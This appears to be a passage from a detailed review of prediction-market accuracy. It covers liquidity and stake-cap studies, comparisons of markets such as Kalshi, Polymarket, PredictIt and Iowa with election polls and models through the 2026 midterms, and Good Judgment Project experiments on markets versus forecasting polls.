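To get around this, Tetlock used changes that TradeSports made to its rules in autumn 2004. The exchange halved fees on contracts priced near zero or a dollar, allowed finer price steps, and then stopped charging people whose limit orders did not execute at once. These changes affected liquidity but not the outcomes of ball games or the stock market. Oddly, liquidity rose in financial contracts and fell in sports contracts. Prices then responded to news more slowly in finance and faster in sport, as we would expect if liquidity itself slows the response.

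The estimated effect is large. Suppose a contract costs 55 cents and the event is going to happen. Narrowing the spread from 4 cents to 2 would prevent the price from rising to 60 in the next half hour.

Tetlock's explanation is that many people who post limit orders don't realize who will accept them. In a tied baseball game, for example, the home team's contract might trade at 50 cents, with offers to sell 1,000 contracts at 51. The home team then scores, making the contract worth 65. If the sellers don't cancel, faster traders buy from them at 51, and the price can't rise further until they have bought all 1,000. With only 50 contracts on offer, the price would rise almost immediately, so the more liquid market stays inaccurate for longer.

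The trading records support him. During an event, when three trades had just taken place within a minute, traders who accepted standing offers made more than a cent per contract on average, slightly above the maximum fee. In quiet periods before the event, the traders who had posted the offers made about 0.8 cents in sport and 1.1 cents in finance. Their offers were useful then because they stopped uninformed buyers from moving the price.

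Standing offers also helped to preserve the favourite-longshot bias. Traders who accepted offers tended to sell longshots and buy favourites, which is the profitable direction, so the traders who had posted the offers were usually on the losing side.

This is good evidence that liquidity can delay a price by minutes, but it is less convincing as a general case against liquidity. Tetlock left out markets with very little trading, very few contracts on offer or a spread above 10 cents, so he didn't compare working markets with nearly empty ones, where a sponsor's money ought to matter most. The rule changes also fell between the summer and winter sports seasons, so the games changed along with the rules. Finally, the theory that noise trading pays for research is about what people find out over weeks, while most of Tetlock's evidence is about how fast traders react to events that need no research,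 such as a run scored on television.

### The PredictIt cap

A cap on stakes is close to the reverse of a subsidy, because it limits what an informed trader can win. PredictIt, which capped stakes at $850 per contract, can therefore be compared with exchanges that let people bet more. Crane and Strumpf report that in the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt scored 0.219 on the national race, while Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and a consensus of British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185.

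The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it comes from a single event. Trump won, so the markets that gave him a higher chance were bound to score better, and PredictIt had given him an average of 53% while the others gave him 57% to 60%. If he had lost, PredictIt would have scored better, at about 0.28 compared with about 0.33 to 0.36 for the others, and the result would have seemed to show that the cap protects prices from overexcited gamblers.

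Trump's victory is very weak evidence that 60% was a more accurate probability than 53%, because it was only 60/53, or 1.13, times as likely if 60% was right as if 53% was. PredictIt's disadvantage nearly disappeared in the few smaller races it listed: 0.193 against Kalshi's 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate races.

Polymarket's score has the same weakness. With no cap, one trader there built up a bet on Trump that the Wall Street Journal put at over $30 million, and some observers suspected manipulation. Polymarket's price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's that month, and it had the best score of all. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap this trader caused. We can't tell from one election whether he made the price more accurate or moved it away from the right number and got lucky.

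The evidence about who traded is stronger, because it doesn't depend on who won. Crane and Strumpf had party registrations for many traders in PredictIt's 2016 presidential market. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a gap of 22 percentage points, and nobody on PredictIt could trade enough to outweigh the partisans. On Kalshi in 2024, where Crane and Strumpf had to infer traders' politics from the local vote, the gap was about 7 points among casual traders and disappeared among the heavy traders who did most of the trading.

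Even that comparison needs some care, because local votes measure partisanship less precisely than party registration does. This by itself makes the Kalshi gap look smaller. Also, only 239 of the 962 PredictIt traders had registered with either major party. Some partisans also bet against their own side. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought Trump contracts more heavily than similar traders did, probably as insurance against the result they feared.

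The damage is clearest in contracts that were almost certain to pay. Crane and Strumpf cite an earlier study of the 2020 election, by Crane and Vinson, which asked whether someone who trusted the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight could have made money on PredictIt. They could have profited only on near-certainties, whose prices PredictIt's fees and position limits kept below a dollar. Traders could see this systematic error before the votes came in. The position limits weren't its only cause, since PredictIt's fees were also high.

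### The House markets

Kalshi's markets on the House of Representatives are the best natural example of how accurate prices are when very little money is traded. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which attracted $236,000 altogether, or an average of under $10,000 each. Kalshi's prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's statistical model, scoring 0.241 against the model's 0.192 (lower is better), and they beat the model in only four districts. Kalshi also did worse than the model on who would control the House, scoring 0.264 against 0.233 on a contract that attracted $424,000.

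Comparing each market with the same model's forecast for the same race is much better than comparing busy markets with quiet ones, because a hard race is hard for both the market and the model. In the 19 Senate races, which drew $10.1 million, Kalshi was very slightly more accurate, scoring 0.090 to the model's 0.094 (lower is better). The market's performance relative to the model therefore seems to improve with the amount of money in it.

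By the rough method used earlier for an $8,000 market, a lone researcher could have expected to make less than $200 per district. That wouldn't pay for a poll, but traders didn't need one because FiveThirtyEight published its forecasts for free. Buying one contract a day in each district, on whichever side the model favored, would have made 58 cents per dollar staked before fees. The usual argument that a market must be at least as good as the best public forecast failed here, presumably because too few people thought the money was worth the effort in the six days they had.

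Alternatively, the model may have been lucky. Forecast errors in House races tend to be correlated, because a national swing that surprises forecasters in one district will surprise them in most, so 24 districts amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to show whether the markets did badly because trading was thin or because they were unlucky that week. Polymarket did about as badly as Kalshi on the 16 districts that both listed, so a fault specific to Kalshi is unlikely, but both markets could have been unlucky.

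### Varying the subsidy itself

The most direct test would be to give larger subsidies to some markets at random and compare the accuracy of their forecasts with the rest. Deck and colleagues came fairly close by running a session in which traders had 50% more money. Prices tracked the right answer no better. The correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.59, but with 20 rounds in each session, that difference could easily be chance.

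Deck and colleagues changed the exchange rate so that 450 units were worth the same in dollars as 300 had been, which means the extra cash wasn't really a subsidy. Traders could place larger bets relative to the price of a contract, but as a group they could not earn more, and there was no further information to buy. We can conclude only that a shortage of cash wasn't what kept prices from being more accurate.

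Subsidies on the big exchanges can't supply the missing evidence, because most go to contracts that people already want to trade, such as those on football. Comparing subsidized and unsubsidized markets would therefore mainly show how football markets differ from others.

A proper trial that scored forecasts against outcomes would also have to be very big. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening and the market price is 70%. The Brier score is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level, a sponsor would need more than 5,000 independent questions in each group. Running two markets on the same question, one with a large subsidy and one with a small one, would cancel out most of the luck, but traders could copy the better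 price from one market to the other.

Rasooly and Rozzi got clear answers from 817 markets because they compared prices with other prices and didn't have to wait for the events. That method works for a push known to contain no information, where any lasting effect is an error, but it can't show whether a subsidy makes prices more accurate. If a subsidized price moves from 50% to 60%, the sponsor can't tell from the movement alone whether somebody has done research or is betting on a hunch.

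## Prediction markets compared with election polls

Researchers can also judge markets by comparing their prices with forecasts made without a market. Elections offer the longest record for this comparison, because pollsters have covered every recent US presidential race and the vote count provides a clear result to check them against.

### The Iowa market and 964 polls

Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They used the vote-share contracts, on which a price of 53 cents is a forecast of 53%. For each poll, they took the market's closing price on the last day of interviewing, before traders could have seen that poll's results. They checked whether the poll or the price was closer to the final split between the two main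 parties.

The market was closer to the election result than the polls 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, compared with 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls. The market had only 155 to 790 active traders per election.

Party conventions help explain the Iowa market's advantage over the polls. A party usually rises in the polls during its convention and then falls back, but Iowa prices hardly followed these bounces. The market did best between 66 and 100 days before the election, when most of the conventions took place, and beat 84% of the polls in that period. Sampling error in individual polls doesn't explain the advantage, because averaging five polls at a time made little difference.

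### Turning a poll into a forecast

A poll measures how people say they would vote today, while a market price forecasts how they will vote on election day. In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argued that a fair comparison requires first converting the poll into a forecast, based on how leads changed in past campaigns.

For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they fitted the equation

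*V* = α + β*P*

where *P* is the incumbent party's share in the latest polls minus 50, and *V* is its share of the final vote minus 50. They used only elections before the one they were forecasting, going back to 1952. Because early leads fade, β is below 0.4 at 200 days and rises to about 0.8 by the end. The constant α is mostly positive, because polls understate support for the incumbent party early on. Leaving α aside, a 60–40 lead becomes a forecast of about 54–46 in the spring and 58–42 on the eve of the election.

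This correction removed the market's lead over the polls. Across every day of the five campaigns, the market's average error was 2.41 points. Polls taken at face value had an average error of 4.46 points, which fell to 2.13 after conversion. Averaging a week of converted polls reduced the error to 1.7 points.

The Iowa market mainly beat people who read polls naively. It is less clear whether it lost to people who read them well. The converted daily polls were more accurate overall because of 1988 and 1992, when their errors were 2.9 and 4.2 points and the market's were 3.9 and 5.7. Over the next three elections, the polls' error averaged 1.2 points and the market's 0.9. Weekly averages favor the polls more, with the market more accurate only in 2000. Traders may have improved with experience, but five elections are too few to tell.

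Erikson and Wlezien also tested Iowa's contracts on the popular-vote winner, which ran from 1992. They used the size of past errors to convert each vote forecast into a probability of winning. For example, if a forecast of 54% typically misses by 5 points, the candidate has about a 79% chance of winning. These probabilities were closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. More than 90 days before the election, prices stayed near 50 cents however large the lead in the polls.

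That result is less decisive than it looks, because counting the days when a forecast was closer to the outcome favors more extreme probabilities. Suppose the leading candidate truly has a 75% chance, the polls imply 95% and the market says 60%. The polls will be closer three times out of four, yet their expected Brier score is 0.228, worse than the market's 0.210. Only four elections had these contracts, so a forecaster who gave extreme probabilities needed little luck to do well on this measure.

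### Correcting the prices too

Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, objected that Erikson and Wlezien had corrected the polls for their known biases but hadn't corrected the market prices for the favourite-longshot bias. He compared corrected polls with corrected prices over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign, in 50 state presidential contests and 24 Senate races.

Rothschild's correction converts an Intrade price into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, multiplies that number by 1.64 and converts the result back into a probability. A price of 60 cents becomes 66%, and 85 cents becomes 96%. Earlier researchers had estimated the multiplier from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004, so he didn't fit it to the 2008 data.

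Before the correction, Intrade was slightly less accurate than FiveThirtyEight, which also turned polls into probabilities. After the correction, Intrade was more accurate, mainly early in the campaign and in races still in doubt. Its advantage in accuracy over the poll-based forecasts was statistically significant until mid-September in the presidential contests, but its advantage over FiveThirtyEight in the Senate races was not significant.

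But the correction moves prices closer to 0 or 100 percent, and more extreme forecasts scored better in 2008. By Rothschild's estimate, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were even more underconfident than the corrected prices, yet he used them as published, without a similar correction.

Another test in the paper deals with this problem by finding the mixture of the two forecasts that best fits the results. Corrected Intrade prices received a weight of 0.98 and FiveThirtyEight 0.85. Only Intrade's weight was statistically significant, and Rothschild concluded that a combined forecast might do as well without the polls. That conclusion is too strong, because the weights are close and each has a standard error of more than 0.4. The test is good evidence that prices added information to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in 2008, but it leaves open whether those forecasts also added information to prices.

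### The markets' best year

The strongest recent result in favor of markets comes from the 2024 campaign. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts over the campaign's last month. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | Nineteen Senate races |
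|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | n/a |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | n/a |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | n/a | n/a |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 |

The last three are models based mainly on polls. Silver Bulletin belongs to Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight and later left it. In the national race, the models gave Trump an average chance of 50% to 51%, so they did about as well as a constant forecast of 50%. The markets in the table gave him an average of 57% to 60%. Two of the models also covered the seven battleground states, and Kalshi beat both of them in every one.

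Correcting polls can introduce errors. Silver's model assumed that Kamala Harris would get a bounce from the Democratic convention in August, so it discounted her polls by one to two points. The bounce never came, and because her polls stayed flat, the discount lowered the model's estimate of her support. Its estimate of Trump's chances drifted up for two weeks and then back down, while market prices and the other models showed no such movement.

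Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a hypothetical trader could have made money on Kalshi by following a model's forecasts. Each day, the trader buys one contract on whichever side is underpriced according to the model. If Trump contracts sell for 57 cents on Kalshi and the model puts his chance of winning at 50%, the trader spends 43 cents on a contract that pays out if Trump loses. This kind of test has an advantage over an average Brier score, which can reward a forecast that drifts predictably toward the outcome.

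In the national race, the trader would have lost every dollar by following The Economist and 92 cents per dollar by following either of the other models. In the battleground states, the trader would have lost 50 cents per dollar by following The Economist and 83 cents by following FiveThirtyEight.

These huge losses mostly reflect Trump's win. On nearly every day of that month, the trader made the same bet against him, which at Kalshi's average price would have made about $1.33 per dollar if he had lost. The profit test is more useful where there are many separate results, and in those cases it showed little difference. In the Senate races, following The Economist lost 7 cents per dollar and following FiveThirtyEight made 5 cents, even though Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score than FiveThirtyEight.

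### How much one election can prove

Trump's victory was weak evidence against PredictIt's prices and only slightly stronger evidence against the models. If one forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance, another gives 60%, and the candidate wins, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16. But the win was only 1.2 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now put a 55% chance on the second being right.

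Reliably telling a 60% chance from a 50% one would take about 200 independent elections, or 800 years of presidential elections. That many results would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The seven battleground states count as seven separate tests only if their results are independent. In that case, a Trump sweep would be 1.2 to the seventh power, or about 3.6, times as likely with a 60% chance in each state as with a 50% chance. If the same national polling error decides all seven, the sweep is only 1.2 times as likely. Trump won all seven. If the states had been seven separate coin tosses, one party or the other would have swept them less than 2% of the time.

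Polls can also miss in the same direction across Senate races. On the morning of the 2026 midterms, the forecaster G. Elliott Morris wrote that Democrats would hold 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the previous two midterms. If the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, Democrats would hold just 50 and probably lack a majority (Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026).

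Whether a model or a market is more accurate can also depend on which question the researcher picks. Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight's model in 2024, reports on his current site, FiftyPlusOne, that the model gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning the popular vote, while Polymarket and Kalshi gave him about 25%. Trump won it, so the model beat both exchanges on this question, with a Brier score of 0.49 against about 0.56.

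The market scores in the table aren't independent confirmation either. Aktuğ and Torul found that prices on most platforms followed Polymarket and Betfair, so good scores for four similar prices are closer to one successful forecast than to four.

### A harsher verdict on the same markets

Clinton and Huang were much less impressed by the 2024 markets than Crane and Strumpf, because only 78% of those on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket did better than chance. That measure counts how often a market favored the right side, so a price of 51% on the winner counts as much as a price of 99%. If a perfectly calibrated market prices one side at 60% in every race, that side will lose 40% of them. The share of correct calls therefore depends heavily on how many of an exchange's questions were easy. Crane and Strumpf avoided this problem by comparing each price with the models' forecasts for the same race.

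Clinton and Huang's other evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on who won. They found that exchanges priced identical contracts differently, and that daily price changes were either only weakly correlated with each other or negatively autocorrelated, meaning that a fall tended to follow a rise the day before. We would expect this if traders overreact and then correct themselves. Clinton and Huang think traders often respond to the market's own movements as well as to politics, which DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes as herd behavior.

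Both verdicts can be right, because prices can leave opportunities for profit and still be good forecasts. If a price is typically 2 points away from the best available estimate, the error adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier score. That gap would matter to a trader, but hardly to someone who only wants to know who is likely to win. A television audience may still mistake small daily price movements for news. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) cited Clinton and Huang's findings as a reason for caution after CNN and CNBC agreed to partner with Kalshi.

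### From 2020 to the 2026 midterms

Markets don't have as clear a lead in other recent elections. In 2020, PredictIt beat FiveThirtyEight in contests whose result was in doubt, according to the earlier study by Crane and Vinson. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) compared PredictIt with The Economist's model in 13 battleground states in 2020. It attributed much of the disagreement between the two to the market's incentives, which distorted prices near zero and a dollar.

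In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight beat Polymarket, PredictIt and the play-money site Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), suggested possible reasons. The markets may have been unlucky, or traders may have got a distorted picture from conservative media. Traders may also have remembered that polls overstated Democrats in 2020 and adjusted the new polls too far toward Republicans. Or markets may not add any information to polls.

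Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026. The table uses the final odds listed in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) and Brier scores calculated from them.

| Forecaster | Chance of Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.002 | 82% | 0.032 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | under 0.001 | 79% | 0.044 |
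| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.058 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 92–93% | 0.005–0.006 | about 50% | about 0.25 |

Two models scored better than both markets, and The Economist scored much worse than the markets in the Senate. But again, these results are hardly any evidence of which forecaster was better. The Democratic Senate victory was only 1.09 times as likely under Silver's 82% forecast as under Kalshi's 75.5%. If Republicans had kept the Senate, The Economist would have had the best score in the table by a wide margin, and Silver the worst.

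Individual races provide more evidence, though errors in different races are still related. The New York Times scored predictions for these races and concluded that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Markets did better than the forecasts as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became out of date.

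Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the newspaper's analysis ranked his own model first over the whole campaign, although markets beat it on individual races in the final days. Morris sells access to his forecasts, so he has an interest in publicizing the ranking, but he also reports the result that favors the markets.

These findings differ from Rothschild's on when markets are most useful. In 2008, corrected prices had their biggest advantage over polls early in the campaign, while in 2026 the markets' advantage was biggest at the end. Erikson and Wlezien also found the Iowa market weakest early on. A late advantage is easy to explain, since traders can react within minutes to a new poll or a candidate's mistake. An early advantage would be more useful to campaigns deciding where to spend money, but the evidence for it is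 less consistent.

News coverage has provided weaker evidence on both sides. The day after the vote, Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets had largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races. This comparison has the original problem of taking polls at face value, and it also uses only a few chosen races. A few days before the vote, the Wall Street Journal had pointed to surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). A list of surprises is no better a test, because even a perfect forecaster's 80% favorites lose one time in five.

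In the four elections from 2020 to 2026, markets did better than the leading poll models in the two presidential years, when polls underestimated Trump. They did worse in 2022 and, on control of Congress, slightly worse than the two best models in 2026. Traders could have produced roughly this record by assuming every time that polls overstate Democrats. They may have had better reasons in 2024, but their success that year doesn't show that they did.

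### Markets read the polls

Traders can see every published poll and model, so comparing markets with polls partly means comparing polls with people who have read them. Erikson and Wlezien found that Iowa market prices moved close to poll-based forecasts in the last 30 days of a campaign. If polling stopped, market prices would lose much of their information.

Without polls, prediction markets would still keep some of their accuracy, because election betting is much older than scientific polling. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that prices predicted US presidential elections far better before polls existed than afterward. One possible reason is that free polls leave traders with less to gain from their own research. But the two periods contain different elections, and the earlier ones may have been easier to predict.

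It is more useful to ask how much a market adds to the best forecast possible from polls alone than to ask which of the two is more accurate. A market could be less accurate and still contain valuable information, or be more accurate through a small improvement to a model that traders had largely copied. Rothschild's mixture test measures what the market adds, and it showed that prices added something in 2008.

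Election markets provide limited evidence about who pays for accurate prices, because newspapers, universities and campaigns pay for most of the polling and traders get the published results for free. Accurate election prices may therefore depend as much on pollsters' budgets as on noise traders' losses.

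## Prediction markets compared with experts and scored forecasters

Election traders can read opinion polls, so we can learn little from their record about whether trading itself is a good way to produce a forecast. The Good Judgment Project ran a better-controlled test during IARPA's forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a prediction poll, and asked both groups the same questions about world events.

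### A market or a poll, chosen at random

The first trial, which Atanasov and others published in 2017, covered 261 events over two seasons and had more than 2,400 participants. Some participants traded with play money through an order book. The others gave probabilities, alone or in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Penn Today reports that the analysis excluded superforecasters, so it compared only ordinary volunteers.

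The team polls were more accurate than the market, but only with the weighting and adjustments described earlier. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov said they reduced error by 10% to 20%. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when a trader would have had to tie up play money for months.

Traders weight their own opinions by deciding how much to bet. Atanasov found that they often misjudged when to bet a lot, and suggested that this might be why the market lost. Poll forecasters who rated themselves as experts weren't reliably more accurate than the rest. Both findings weaken the argument that markets benefit from letting people stake more on what they know best. He added that real money and thousands of traders might change the result.

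The trial may also have used the wrong kind of market for a crowd of that size. In the tournament's third season, the project ran an order book alongside a market based on Hanson's LMSR. One had 664 people and the other 679, and the comparison covered 147 questions. Atanasov and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the LMSR, a statistically significant difference. On yes-or-no questions, the project's scores are double the usual Brier scores. The order book did worst early in a question and on questions with fewer than 100 traders. The two markets were nearly equal in accuracy by the time questions closed.

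This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on subsidies, because traders can win play money from an LMSR program, while in an order book they can win it only from each other. But the LMSR also always quotes a price, while the last trade in an order book may be days old, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the subsidy from the benefit of a fresh price.

### Ordinary crowds and elite ones

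In the fourth season, the project used the LMSR for all its markets and let some superforecasters trade. The table shows average Brier scores on 136 questions; lower scores are better.

| Crowd | Market | Poll, simple average | Poll, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 traders, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 traders, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

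Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045. Using a poll with the full formula instead of a market improved it by about 0.015, though that difference could be due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gave the correct answer a 67% chance would score about the same as the ordinary market, and someone who always gave it 72% would match the best poll.

The comparison among superforecasters is weaker evidence than the one among ordinary volunteers, because the project didn't randomly assign superforecasters to polls or markets. Experienced superforecasters could choose, and mostly picked polls, while most newcomers stayed with the system in which they had qualified. Poll teams could also discuss the questions, while traders worked alone.

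The superforecasters' market seems to have done worse than their poll mainly because its prices were too close to 50%. When Atanasov and colleagues pushed the prices away from 50% by the same amount as they had pushed the poll's forecasts, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, almost matching the poll's. The traders were nearly as good as the poll at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

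The market's settings may explain why prices didn't move far enough. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, each contract paid $100, and the liquidity parameter, *b*, was 250 contracts. At those settings, moving a price from 50% to 90% costs about $40,000, and a trader who staked the whole starting sum on one question could move it only to about 66%. Others could push it further, and successful traders had more to spend, but a smaller *b* would have let each trader move prices further with the same money. A sponsor who sets a larger *b* pays traders more for research but also makes it more expensive for them to act on what they find.

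### What traders believed but did not bet on

If a price contained everything the traders knew, asking them for their opinions couldn't improve it. The project tested this in the third season with 535 people assigned to an order-book market. Whenever they placed an order, they had to give their own estimate of the event's probability.

On 113 yes-or-no questions, the market price had an average Brier score of 0.227, where lower is better. A simple average of the probabilities people stated did much worse, at 0.283. Using only the most recent fifth of them lowered the score to 0.249, giving accurate people more weight lowered it to 0.217, and extremizing (moving the average closer to 0 or 1) lowered it to 0.210. That was not significantly better than the price. But the average of the price and the adjusted probabilities was significantly better than the price alone, and it was closer to the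 outcome than the price was on 85% of the questions.

The traders had useful information that the price did not reflect. Their stated beliefs helped most when the spread was wide and the outcome was months away. The price was the better forecast just before a question closed, when the spread was narrow. The 50 most active traders accounted for 70% of the contracts ordered, which left everyone else with little influence on the price.

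Some of the improvement may have come from smoothing out random swings in the price. The researchers took the last trade before midnight as the market's forecast, and one odd trade can move that price by several points. The participants also had little reason to correct it, because their pay didn't depend on how well they traded. Traders who can win real money should be more likely to bet against a price they think is wrong.

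### The intelligence community's market

US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market in which analysts with access to classified information trade with points. A popular claim is that superforecasters beat these analysts by 30%. Penn Today repeated a version of it in 2017.

The comparison behind the claim was actually between the analysts' market and the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining poll forecasts. It covered 139 questions, according to Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. The market had a Brier score of 0.23, and the formula scored 0.15, about a third lower. The formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as several dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since corrected its website. It says that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts,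 and that superforecasters had no market of their own until the tournament's fourth year.

The volunteers' own market was only slightly more accurate than the analysts' market. Most of the 30% gap therefore seems to come from comparing a well-tuned poll with a market, and much less from amateurs knowing more than professionals. Polling the analysts and combining their answers by the same formula might have made the gap much smaller.

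Reviews of the wider evidence have also become more cautious. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) separated the claim that forecasters beat the public from the much stronger claim that they beat experts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters*, from the Institute for Progress, concluded that the best forecasters seem slightly better than subject experts, and that the few available studies don't support a huge advantage for forecasters in general.

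Intelligence analysts normally write reports instead of stating probabilities. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) therefore compared the analysts' market with 41 such reports. Other analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. By this measure, the market was significantly more accurate.

A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), pointed out that the readers' own forecasts had been about as accurate as the market's. If so, the reports' main problem may have been vague writing, and asking each analyst for a number might have fixed it. It also noted that traders choose to take part, get feedback on every question and can update their forecasts, while a report often has to meet a policymaker's deadline.

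Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) see crowd forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis, and were puzzled that the agencies made almost no use of them in their reporting even after these programs had done well.

### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Economists publish forecasts before most official statistics come out, so their forecasts are easy to compare with market prices. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a summary of professional forecasts collected shortly before each release. Kalshi lists contracts on a range of thresholds, such as inflation above 2.5% or above 2.6%. The paper uses the prices of these contracts to calculate a probability for each possible figure, and then the mean, the median and the most likely value.

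The table shows the average error on the day of release, in percentage points, using data since 2022.

| Statistic | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

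Kalshi was about as accurate as the economists on core inflation and unemployment, and probably a little better on headline inflation. Diercks and colleagues also compared squared errors, for a total of 18 comparisons. At the 10% level, Kalshi was significantly better in three of these, all on headline inflation, and significantly worse in none. We would expect one or two such results by chance.

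The biggest improvement in the table is 22%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Prediction markets beat Wall Street inflation forecasts by 40% in 25-month study* (2025) reports a much bigger one, but that study came from Kalshi itself.

Kalshi's record looks even better on interest rates than on inflation. On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting, the outcome its traders thought most likely happened every time, a significant improvement on the forecasts implied by interest rate futures. But its advantage over futures comes from a single meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point, which Kalshi's traders had thought more likely than a quarter-point cut. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of the New York Fed's survey of professionals.

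Traders can also read the consensus before they bet, so we would expect them to at least match it. Kalshi's more distinctive advantage is that its prices are available months before the consensus and change within minutes of news. In the summer of 2025, for instance, the implied chance of a July rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report. The prices also give probabilities for unusual outcomes, which a single consensus figure does not.

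Diercks and colleagues found some signs that prices overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, as we would expect if some traders were hedging.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that Good Judgment's superforecasters predicted central bank decisions more accurately than Polymarket did, across 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days. When each meeting counted equally, their average Brier score was 0.102, compared with 0.126 for Polymarket.

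Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts and so has a financial interest in the result. The 1,756 daily forecasts are also not independent. A price that is too low on Monday will probably still be too low on Tuesday, and all the forecasts for one meeting share the same outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 1,756.

In a Bloomberg News article that Advisor Perspectives republished, Aaron Brown reanalyzed the forecasts. He calculated that betting a dollar on Polymarket each time the superforecasters disagreed with the price would have made $477 on 6,393 bets, or 7.5%. He also found that a mixture of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket was more accurate than either alone. Brown chose those weights after seeing the results, which overstates the mixture's accuracy, but the finding fits the tournament's evidence that prices and stated probabilities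 each contain information the other lacks.

### Company earnings

In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts on whether a company's quarterly earnings would exceed analysts' average forecast. Each contract uses the forecast at the time it opens, usually about a week before the announcement. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 299 contracts, which attracted an average of $23,000 each. In the paper's March 2026 version, the price one day before the announcement was on the right side of 50% for 77% of contracts. The corresponding figure for analysts was 62%.

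The difference of 15 percentage points is less impressive than it sounds, because companies usually beat the analysts' forecast. Analysts have an incentive to set forecasts low to please the companies they cover. In the sample, 74% of companies beat the forecast, so someone who answered "beat" every time would have been right almost as often as the market. The market predicted a miss on roughly 53 contracts and was right on about 32 of them. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

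Seven days before the announcement, the market was right only 68% of the time, which is worse than always answering "beat". If we take the figures at face value, 9 of the 15 points come from what traders learned in the final week, but the true share is uncertain because only 139 contracts had a price that early.

The 62% is also based on predictions that Gómez-Cram and colleagues inferred from analysts' revisions. Analysts forecast earnings in dollars per share, and the researchers counted an upward revision after the contract opened as a prediction of "beat" and a downward one as a prediction of "miss". But an analyst who lowers a forecast by a cent may still expect the company to beat the old average. Only 171 contracts had a revision, so the two percentages come from different sets of companies.

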